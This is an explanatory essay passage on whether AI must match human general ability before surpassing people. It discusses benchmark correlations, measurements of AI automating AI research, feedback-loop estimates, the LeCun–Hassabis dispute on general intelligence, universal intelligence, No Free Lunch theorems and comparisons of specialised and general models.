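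*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) warns that a common factor in one set of models need not carry over to later ones, and cites Krakauer's result as an example. It also describes a study that ranked language models by their scores on psychological questionnaires made for people. The ranking did not match how the models behaved on related tasks, and for sexism and racism it was reversed, so a test may measure something different in a machine than it does in people.

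A machine's abilities can be perfectly correlated and still be very unequal. In the worked example, all five abilities double together, so tests of any of them would rank successive versions of the machine in the same order, but its mathematics would still be 128 times its memory. Correlation shows that models better at one thing are also better at another, but not how either ability compares with the human level.

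The common factor is evidence against the version of the example in which one ability stalls permanently. If general improvements raise every ability, a weak one should eventually reach human level too. But the benchmarks can show this only for abilities on which models differ. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing memories, and a test on which every model scores zero cannot correlate with any other test. This evidence is therefore weakest for the abilities most likely to delay human parity.

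### Will people and machines stay incomparable?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are many possible goals and environments and no neutral way to weight them, so any overall score depends on arbitrary choices, as the different averages in the worked example do. They agree with the philosopher Susan Schneider that "strict AGI", a machine that performs like a normal person across ordinary mental tasks, is not a necessary step towards superintelligence. Even on a single scale, a machine could pass through human level overall with a completely different mix of strengths from a person's.

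The correlations between benchmarks count somewhat against this view, because a single score loses little information when abilities rise and fall together. Chilson and Schwitzgebel can answer that benchmarks cover only a small part of what an intelligent being could do. Language models already beat the average person on IQ tests, but few people would conclude that they can do everything a person with the same IQ can.

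Their argument that strict AGI is unnecessary is stronger than their forecast that machines will probably never surpass us in virtually everything. They expect people to keep some advantages as long as AI's architecture differs from the brain's. That difference is a good reason to expect a different profile of abilities, but not to expect that some of those abilities will stay below ours. In the fifth year of the worked example, the machine's abilities would stand at 256, 32, 16, 8 and 2, so it would be better than a person at all five despite having a very different profile.

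The computer scientist Boaz Barak makes a more limited claim in *The shape of AGI*, an essay from the time of GPT-4. He expects AI and people to remain incomparable even after AI can do most tasks in most remote jobs at an above-median level, and this period may last longer than the time it takes to reach that point. One reason is that ability grows roughly with the logarithm of computing power. He estimates that GPT-4 took about 100 times as much computing to train as GPT-3.5, yet he compares the improvement to the difference between a high-school student and a college student. The other reason is that a model that does a job half as well as a person is better than people at some of the skills involved and much worse at others, and a larger model improves these skills by different amounts. GPT-4 scored above the median in many school examinations but lost at noughts and crosses without recognising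 that it had lost.

A reader objected that new skills can reinforce one another and make progress much faster than simple extrapolation suggests. In 2021 researchers estimated that, without better algorithms, a language model would need 10³⁵ parameters (adjustable numbers) to score 40% on MATH, a mathematics test. Two years later GPT-4 scored 73% by reasoning step by step, running code and checking its own work. Barak replied that such advances would speed up progress without changing its general shape.

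The exchange is mostly about speed, but Barak's forecast depends more on whether the weak skills catch up with the strong ones. Better models may well have stopped losing at noughts and crosses, but fixing individual failures does not close the gap if the strong skills improve just as fast. The weakest skills would have to improve fastest. Some of them did between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Reasoning about novel problems rose from zero to seven points and hearing from zero to six, but the ability to store new memories did not improve.

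## Does automated AI research require human-level general ability?

AI may not have to reach human level in general before it surpasses us, but it must first do AI research at least as well as good researchers do. How much weaker this requirement is depends on what researchers' work involves. If they mostly write programs, a specialised system could replace them, but if they also need planning, judgement and persuasion, their replacement will have to be fairly general.

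### What AI researchers do

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks that make up AI research and development at a leading company. It sorts them into six groups: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them.

Building and running probably require the least breadth, because researchers can often fix the goal in advance and let a program check the result. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a 4-times speed-up. The speed-up depends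 on how inefficient the starting code is, so this result does not mean Claude can make real training runs 52 times faster.

AI can also design experiments well when the goal is clear. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. A strong model does worse when it learns from a weak model's answers than from correct ones, and the task was to close as much of that gap as possible. Two human researchers closed about 23% of it in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

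Deciding and analysing are harder to reduce to a score. Someone has to judge whether a question matters, whether a surprising result is real and when an approach is a dead end. Researchers interviewed for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) considered engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas. They said that forming a hypothesis is quick and implementing it is slow, but that both are crucial.

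Of the tasks in research, communicating seems to draw most on human social abilities, but an automated researcher may need it least. Epoch AI points out that AI systems might not need to write memos summarising their results if they can share them in other ways. A list of what human researchers do can therefore overstate what an automated researcher must be able to do. It can also omit tasks that automation creates, such as checking the work of thousands of agents.

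### Why a small human share matters so much

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time taken by the part that speeds up, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is the speed-up of the whole job. Suppose a research project takes people 100 weeks, and AI can do 80 weeks' worth of it 100 times faster. Those 80 weeks shrink to 0.8 and the other 20 don't change, so the project takes 20.8 weeks. It runs about 4.8 times faster, and people's work accounts for 96% of the time. If AI can do 99 weeks' worth at that speed, the project takes 1.99 weeks and runs about 50 times faster.

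| Share that AI does 100 times faster | Length of a 100-week project | Overall speed-up | Speed-up if AI's share took no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.5 weeks | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 20.8 weeks | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 10.9 weeks | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 5.95 weeks | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 1.99 weeks | 50 | 100 |

Once AI does its share of the work 100 times faster, more speed adds little. If that share is 80%, an infinitely fast AI would raise the overall speed-up only from 4.8 times to 5, while extending AI to half of the remaining work would raise it to 9.2. Progress then depends mostly on the abilities that AI still lacks. This is the best reason to think that breadth matters even for a system that only does research.

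The table also suggests that AI can make a large difference before it has every research ability. Research runs almost five times faster even when AI can't do a fifth of the work. The evaluation group METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic risk report for missing the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

The law assumes that the human part of the work stays the same size, but in practice it can grow or shrink. Anthropic found that when Claude wrote more code, people had more code to review, and review became a bottleneck. But a company can reorganise the work to use less human time, for instance by running ten cheap experiments instead of holding a meeting to choose one.

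### Measurements from AI companies

In September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which applies a scale from Epoch AI to the company's own work. The scale runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that more than 90% was at level 3 or above, with none at level 5.

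Anthropic's own models produced the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. If Claude overestimates its own contribution, the index will be too high. The scale is also subjective no matter who applies it, as Epoch AI acknowledges.

The 26% is not the p in Amdahl's law, because people still spend time supervising the work that Claude leads, and the index does not measure speedup. Suppose, for illustration, that the 26% runs 100 times faster, another 64% runs twice as fast and the last 10% does not change. Research as a whole would then run about 2.4 times faster, and the work that had doubled in speed would take up about three-quarters of the remaining time.

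OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern". *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that does clearly specified research jobs for the people directing it, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

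OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but humans intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up very little of the text the agents produced. This could mean that agents plan badly or that researchers prefer to plan for themselves, but it may also be because plans are much shorter than programs.

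Neither company's figures measure how much AI speeds up research, and staff estimates are a weak substitute. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, which Anthropic thinks is somewhat too high. METR found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its size and framing and partly because such questions are hard to answer accurately.

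Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement directly. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a session in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the researcher or the model had suggested the better next step. Anthropic's best model won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

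These numbers overstate the model's ability, because Anthropic selected moments when the researcher had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So Claude can often improve on a researcher's mistakes, but a laboratory that always followed its advice would give up many of its researchers' good decisions.

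### Research without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research questions with no fixed score to improve. These were the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differs from what a model for tabular data can handle. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model and additional credits for experiments. The researchers who had written the two papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

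The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and the only technical fault that people had to fix was in the software that ran the agents. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. But the authors rejected both papers, giving one a score of 2 out of 6 and the other a 1.

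The agents started with hypotheses similar to the original authors' but abandoned them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. The agent that studied personas had planned at least 36 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The other agent tried a few signals, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal existed. One of the original authors called that conclusion a "huge leap". Each agent used less than half of its model budget.

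The agents also had AI reviewers, which identified many of the faults that the authors later found. The agents' own reviewer did not recommend acceptance in any round of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of rethinking their methods.

The agents failed mainly at planning their time, judging how much their results showed and changing their approach. People need these abilities in almost any demanding job. If an AI must acquire them before it can do research on its own, the system that automates AI research will be more general than a programming tool, even if it lacks some human abilities.

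Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers had their own preferred approaches and knew that AI had written what they were grading. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures, so a fault in the original software is less likely to explain them. They plan further tests with newer models, including Opus 5, which may do better.

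### Can scale replace judgement?

A system with poor judgement might make up for it by trying more ideas. Suppose that one in five of a good researcher's ideas works, but only one in a hundred of an agent's. The agent must then test twenty times as many ideas for each success. The extra tests are affordable at a dollar each but prohibitively expensive at a million. The agent also needs a reliable way to recognise which ideas worked.

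Anthropic's project on weak supervisors had the advantages of cheap experiments and an automatic score. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment had no such score. Their AI reviewers correctly rejected two bad papers, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reviewer who rejects everything would have done the same. Nobody knows whether they would have recognised a good paper.

Anthropic argues that AI could drive much of the field's progress without good research taste. Breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly make a system larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Genewein and colleagues likewise attribute most gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. If this is right, judgement about big ideas matters only occasionally. Kirgis and colleagues caution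 that they do not know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended research and how much is improving a known score.

The weakness in Anthropic's argument is that easy improvements can run out. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models run more efficiently, and less with new model architectures. They warn that this could produce a "growth spurt" that then stalls. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing, and AI makes one 100 times as efficient. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so training becomes only about twice as efficient, and further work on the improved process can save at most another half a unit. Some improvements also have a fixed limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's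 capacity can at most double its speed.

Scale can therefore replace judgement only for some kinds of research, and only while there are still improvements that take few resources to find and can be checked. An AI without judgement might make rapid progress for a year or two and then stall until a person supplies the next idea.

### Waiting for experiments

Even an automated researcher with perfect judgement would have to wait for its experiments to finish. If a ten-week project includes four weeks of training runs, an AI that did everything else instantly would make the project only 2.5 times faster. The essay *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* therefore distinguishes the speed of research labour from the speed of AI progress. Making every employee work five times faster would not necessarily make AI improve five times faster, because research requires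 more than labour.

Computing is another limit, and AI companies use a great deal of it on research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, with the rest going into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. Computing would be less of a limit if better researchers could get the same results from fewer experiments, but attempts to estimate how far labour can replace experiments have been inconclusive.

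OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink. Its researchers already seem to want to run more experiments than the available computing power allows. When OpenAI put new security restrictions on its Astra model in August, the computing power used to train Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved about 85% of the freed capacity to other models.

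A shortage of computing power is a reason to expect slower progress, but even an AI with every human ability would have to wait for the same training runs. The shortage is therefore no reason to think that AI must match people in everything before it can automate AI research.

### Can the feedback sustain itself?

AI that speeds up AI research creates a feedback loop, because better models help researchers build still better ones. I. J. Good thought that such a loop would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is strong enough to produce *self-sustaining acceleration*, their term for AI progress that keeps speeding up even if nobody adds researchers or computers. Full automation of research does not guarantee this, since each improvement may be harder to find than the last. It could also happen without full automation, if AI sped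 up a fixed number of human researchers enough to keep the loop going.

Their rough estimate follows an improvement once around the loop:

1. Researchers make training algorithms 1% more efficient, so the same computers produce a slightly better model.
2. The new model scores about 0.065 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks.
3. The better model makes AI research more productive. How much more is the main unknown.
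4. The extra research makes algorithms more efficient again. Cunningham and colleagues assume that 1% more research effort eventually yields 1% more efficiency, because both have recently grown about threefold a year.

The loop sustains itself if a 1% improvement leads to a further improvement of more than 1%. For that, each point on the index must raise research productivity by more than 1/0.065, or about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, a 1% improvement leads to another of about 0.6%, then one of about a third of a percent. The gains die away, like the halving gains that worried Chalmers, unless people keep adding researchers and computers.

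The gap between 9% and 15% is small given how uncertain the inputs are. The 9% comes from reported productivity gains, which people tend to overestimate, but Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising. The 15% depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. They assume a threefold gain each year but also list an estimate of tenfold. Using the tenfold estimate lowers the threshold to about 7%, which would mean the loop is already sustaining itself. If research effort has instead grown sixfold a year while algorithms improved threefold, the threshold rises to about 25%. The calculation is useful because it identifies what AI companies would have to measure, but it cannot yet settle the dispute.

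Some people at AI companies expect much more automation soon. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a more than 60% chance that an AI will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist considers this acceleration dangerous enough to call for AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

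These forecasts are compatible with the view of Cunningham and colleagues, who do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Clark's forecast is about who does the work rather than whether progress speeds up, and an AI could train its successor without human help even if each improvement were smaller than the last. The disagreement is mainly about how quickly the 9% will rise, which depends partly on whether AI acquires the judgement that Claude's agents lacked.

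The feedback loop in AI research does not require general ability. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research. They could accelerate while the broad ones did not, if computers can learn to improve algorithms from plentiful, easily checked practice but lack good data for other work. The result might be an AI that is far better than any person at training AI models but still cannot reconcile a company's accounts. It would not be a superintelligence, but it might lead to one if it found a way to give its successors the abilities it lacked.

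## Should AI aim to be general or specialised?

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should make AI specialised and far better than people at what it does, rather than try to match the whole range of human abilities. One of the paper's four authors is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

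### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that human intelligence is itself specialised. Evolution made people good at the tasks that survival required, and we feel general only because we cannot perceive our own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who plays far worse than a good chess program even though many regard him as the best chess player in history. People are very useful despite being specialised, so a machine doesn't have to be general to be useful either.

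They propose to replace AGI with *superhuman adaptable intelligence* (SAI). A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that people cannot do. Progress towards SAI means learning new skills faster rather than having more of them. A system with SAI might be unable to play chess today, but it could quickly learn to beat Magnus Carlsen.

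The paper sets three conditions for a good definition of the field's goal: the goal must be achievable, the definition must be consistent, and researchers must be able to measure progress. Most definitions of AGI fail at least one. The definition in OpenAI's charter, for instance, would require testing an ever-growing set of jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, based on a "well-educated adult", is inconsistent because it describes merely human abilities as general.

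SAI has some of the same problems. The paper's summary limits it to "anything important" that people can do, but the full definition covers any human task, so it is as broad as the strictest definitions of AGI. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave open what makes a task useful. Speed of learning is hard to reduce to one number. If one system learns chess in an hour and contract law in ten days, while another takes five days for each, which one learns faster depends on how much weight each task gets.

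SAI also requires less specialisation than the paper's title suggests, because the system must be able to learn almost anything, even if each skill it acquires is narrow.

To build such a system, Goldfeder and colleagues favour self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from the structure of unlabelled data, and world models, which predict the consequences of actions. They doubt that language models will become such systems by producing text one piece at a time. LeCun argues that if each piece has a probability *e* of being wrong, the chance that *n* pieces are all correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With a 1% error rate, that is about 37% after 100 pieces and practically zero after 1,000. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them. Current models check and revise their work, which helps to explain how they can write programs tens of thousands of lines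 long.

### LeCun and Hassabis

LeCun had already made this case on a podcast in late 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence is the ability to act well in every environment a computer could simulate. Hassabis used "general" for an architecture that could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He considers both the human brain and AI foundation models general in this sense because they are approximately Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis.

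Hassabis conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he thought the chess example missed the point. He was impressed that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people are neither universal nor general. Even if the brain is approximately a Turing machine, which they doubt, it has limited memory, time and attention, so it can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

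Neither argument settles much. Hassabis's criterion does little to distinguish an intelligent system from a merely programmable one, because an ordinary laptop with unlimited memory would also be a Turing machine. Counting possible problems doesn't distinguish them either. Ten yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output allow 2¹⁰²⁴ possible functions, a number with 309 digits. No finite system can learn more than a tiny fraction of them, and nearly all are arbitrary tables that nobody would want to learn. The measure that matters in practice is the number of tasks people care about that a system can learn with realistic resources, and LeCun and Hassabis may disagree about that less than they seem to.

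They also held fairly similar views on the state of the technology. Fortune (2026) reports that at Davos in January both men said today's large language models are not a path to human-level intelligence, and Hassabis described current systems as "nowhere near" it. Their views have since diverged. In a later report by The Decoder, Hassabis says humanity is in the foothills of the singularity, while LeCun says current models aren't intelligent, because intelligence means solving new problems without training for them.

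### A measure over all tasks

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter gave universal intelligence a formal definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007):

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. It could be a game, a puzzle or a job with a score.
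- E is the set of all environments that a computer can simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each additional bit.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

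Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only three environments: a guessing game with a complexity of 2 bits, a maze with 5 and chess with 20. Their weights are 1/4, 1/32 and about one in a million. An agent that earns the full reward at chess and nothing elsewhere scores about 0.000001. An agent that earns half the reward in both the guessing game and the maze, but none at chess, scores 0.14.

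Legg and Hutter agree about Deep Blue, which they rank below a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards, because the simple program can exploit basic patterns in many environments. If someone changed the rules of chess, they note, Kasparov would still be formidable, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. But they also call the human brain "quite specialised", since much of it processes information from the human senses, and they suspect that people might not score very high on their measure.

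No computer can calculate the score exactly, because Kolmogorov complexity is not computable. The score also depends on the choice of reference machine, which is roughly the programming language used to measure the length of programs. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that environments with a complexity of up to 100 bits determine almost the whole score, although nearly all environments are more complex than that.

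Goldfeder and colleagues object that no system with finite resources could do well in so many environments, because dividing a fixed amount of energy among infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each. This objection would be decisive if all tasks counted equally, but simple environments carry nearly all the weight, so an agent can concentrate on them and neglect the rest. The more serious problem is that those simple environments may have little to do with what people want from AI.

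The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter devised in theory and no computer could run. Genewein and colleagues note that a more specialised algorithm may beat AIXI on a fixed set of tests. As the set broadens towards all computable tasks, AIXI is certain to overtake it eventually. On this account, the advantage of being general depends on how wide a range of tasks one cares about.

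### No Free Lunch

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem, which they summarise as saying that no single general-purpose algorithm works best for every problem. The precise theorem is about search. Imagine a finite set of candidate solutions and a function *f* that gives each candidate a cost. An algorithm examines the candidates one at a time, never the same one twice, and learns nothing about *f* except the costs it has seen. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state that for any two such algorithms *a* and *b*, any number of steps *m*, any performance measure *c* and any score *k*:

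Σ δ(k, c(Y(f, m, a))) = Σ δ(k, c(Y(f, m, b))), summed over every possible function f

Here Y(f, m, a) is the list of values of *f* that algorithm *a* has found after *m* steps, and δ is 1 if its two arguments are equal and 0 otherwise. Each side counts the problems on which an algorithm scores exactly *k*. The two counts are always equal, so if all functions are equally likely, no algorithm is better than any other on average.

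For example, if each of three closed boxes may or may not contain a prize, there are eight possible arrangements. A searcher who opens the left box first finds a prize on the first try in four of them, and so does a searcher who opens the middle box first. No rule for choosing the first box can do better.

Now suppose there are always exactly two prizes, in neighbouring boxes. They must be in either the left and middle boxes or the middle and right boxes. The searcher who starts in the middle always finds a prize in the first box, while the one who starts on the left does so only half the time.

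The equality failed because the two-prize set lacks the arrangement with prizes in the outer boxes. Igel and Toussaint describe a sharper theorem, in which all algorithms perform equally on a set of equally likely functions if and only if the set contains every rearrangement of each of its members. Real problems usually fail this condition too. They fail it, for example, if neighbouring candidates never differ in score by the maximum possible amount.

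Under a similar theorem for machine learning, every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples across all possible yes-or-no problems. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real data look nothing like a random draw from those problems. Random data are almost impossible to compress. At most about one random bit string in a thousand has a description at least 11 bits shorter than the string itself. Real datasets compress well because they contain patterns, and neural networks prefer simple patterns.

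Goldblum and colleagues tested how far this preference extends. They took tables of data with no spatial structure, such as records of airline delays and clicks on advertisements, rearranged them as images and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. They proved that the networks would do much better than chance on unseen examples. They also found that both GPT-3 and untrained language models favoured number sequences with simple rules. One kind of learner can therefore work across very different fields.

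Wolpert, who proved the first of these theorems, never claimed that all problems are equally likely. But in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he cautions that showing that some are more likely than others does not tell anyone which algorithm to use. Someone who prefers learners that look for simple patterns is making an assumption about the world that the theorem cannot confirm.

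So the theorem supports a weaker conclusion than Goldfeder and colleagues draw. An algorithm does well when it fits the problems it meets, and those problems may come from one field or from hundreds of fields with similar patterns. Whether to build separate systems for proteins and laundry depends on how similar the patterns in those two fields are.

### When tasks help or hurt each other

Learning one task can make a system better at another, which researchers call *positive transfer*. A model that has learned Spanish needs less text to learn Portuguese. Learning one task can also make a system worse at another, called *negative transfer*, because the two need the same limited capacity or require conflicting changes to the model's settings.

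A small calculation shows when each occurs. A program must estimate the average delivery time in each of two cities, using records that each differ from their city's true average by about a day. It can estimate each city separately or pool the records and use one estimate for both. The table gives the expected squared error for each city.

| Records per city | Separate estimates | Pooled, true averages 0.2 days apart | Pooled, true averages 2 days apart |
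|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.51 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.015 | 1.005 |

When the cities are similar and records are scarce, pooling nearly halves the error. Its advantage disappears at 50 records per city, and beyond that the small difference between the cities matters more than the extra data. When the cities are very different, pooling is worse even with few records.

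A larger model can avoid the choice by learning what the cities share and how they differ. Some large models contain many sub-networks and send each piece of input to only a few of them. Goldfeder and colleagues regard this design as an admission that specialisation works, since a model that appears general is specialised internally. That may be right, but it makes their thesis hard to test. If a general model beats a specialist, they can say that it must have specialised internally, even though it is still a general model to someone choosing between products.

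### How specialists have fared

AlphaFold is the paper's best example of a specialist. DeepMind designed AlphaFold's network and training to predict protein shapes, and it was much more accurate than earlier methods. Goldfeder and colleagues expect that an AI that also had to fold laundry would predict protein shapes less accurately.

That is only a prediction. AlphaFold beat other specialised protein programs, which doesn't show that a general model with the same data and computing power would have lost. Still, protein folding favours a specialist because the answer is a precise set of coordinates, laboratories had spent decades determining structures that a program could learn from, and training on unrelated text such as novels probably doesn't help much.

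Finance was a more direct test. In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg trained a language model with 50 billion parameters on part of a collection of more than 700 billion tokens (pieces of text). The collection included financial documents that Bloomberg's analysts had gathered over forty years. *BloombergGPT* (2023) reports that the model vastly outperformed existing models on financial tasks. Within months, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, compared the Bloomberg model's published scores with those of GPT-4, which had no special training in finance, and those of small models that other researchers had trained for a single task. All the scores are out of 100.

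| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small single-task model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the mood of financial news | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Judging the mood towards a particular company or topic | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Classifying commodity headlines | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| Identifying relations between names | – | 47 | 56 |
| Answering questions in a conversation about figures | 43 | 76 | 61 |

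GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks both were tested on. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's larger size may be the reason, so the result doesn't show that general training works better than specialised training for models of the same size. Still, training on forty years of collected documents wasn't enough for BloombergGPT to match a stronger general model on most of these tasks.

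The small models did better than BloombergGPT throughout, and clearly beat GPT-4 on three tasks. But their performance could depend heavily on their training data. One method scored 83 at finding names when it was trained on financial documents very similar to the test documents, but only 17 when it was trained on general text.

In mathematics, general systems caught up with specialised ones within a year. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes proofs in a formal language that a computer can check, and AlphaGeometry 2, a geometry program, solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into the formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days. In July 2025 an advanced version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI reasoning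 model each solved five of the six new problems and scored 35, enough for gold. Both worked in ordinary language and kept to the contestants' time limit, though Gemini had received extra mathematical training and so wasn't purely general. By 2026 general models could solve nearly all of the hardest FrontierMath problems.

Lean, the formal language AlphaProof used, is still in use as a tool. Many of the recent AI-written manuscripts that Genewein and colleagues list are written in it. A general model can therefore get the benefits of a narrow program by using one.

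General models also mostly outperformed specialised ones in tests from 2026. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), which tests reasoning about images of real experiments, reports average scores of 37.3% for 24 general models and 25.0% for four science specialists. The best specialist scored 29.0%, ahead of several mid-ranking general models. *ELBench* (2026) tested two models that developers had adapted for education, and neither led in either of its two education categories. General models matched or passed their education scores within months through ordinary updates.

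These comparisons do not isolate the effect of specialisation, because the models also differ in size and age. In *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models* (2026), scores on astronomy questions vary widely even among general models: 0.10 for one with 4 billion parameters, 0.39 for a newer one with 31 billion, and 0.67 for GPT-5.5. A specialist built on a small or old model therefore starts far behind larger, newer general models.

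### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, concluded from decades of AI research that methods which make use of growing computing power eventually beat methods that depend on human knowledge of a subject. In chess and Go, for example, programs that relied on search and learning overtook programs that researchers had built around human strategy. The lesson is bitter because researchers like to build in their own knowledge, and doing so often helps at first.

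Goldfeder and colleagues accept this lesson, which seems to count against specialists, but they distinguish knowledge of a field from focus on it. As computers improve, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a protein-folding system, but the system will still benefit from working only on proteins. For example, DeepMind gave AlphaZero the rules of chess but no human strategy, and the version that mastered chess played nothing else.

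The distinction is sound, but it does not show that specialising is always better. A specialist that learns only from its own field misses whatever it could have learned from others. This mattered little for AlphaZero, which could generate as many games as it needed by playing itself. Bloomberg could not generate unlimited financial documents, and much of what a model needs to answer questions about company accounts, such as arithmetic and ordinary reading, comes from outside finance.

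More computing power is not enough by itself either. Genewein and colleagues point out that brute-force search fails in almost every realistic problem, including chess, and that breakthroughs come from searching more efficiently. A designer can make search more efficient by building in good assumptions about one field. A general model may also learn such assumptions from broad data, and the olympiad results suggest that it can do so in mathematics.

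### When each design does better

A specialist's prospects depend on both data and shared structure, as in the delivery example. They are best when its field has plenty of data or an automatic score, and when knowledge from other fields is of little help, as with board games and probably protein folding. Where examples are scarce and the task draws on language, reasoning and everyday knowledge, a general model can use what it has learned from other tasks. *ELBench* suggests that this happened in education, since much teaching material is public and general models have probably already been trained on it.

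Even a well-trained model can perform worse as a general agent than as an agent for one field. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) compares the same models in both roles. Most did substantially worse as general agents, with average relative drops of 10% to 30%. With a drop of that size, an agent that had completed 50% of tasks would complete only 35% to 45%. A company with one well-defined job for an agent may therefore get better results by restricting it to that job, without training a new model.

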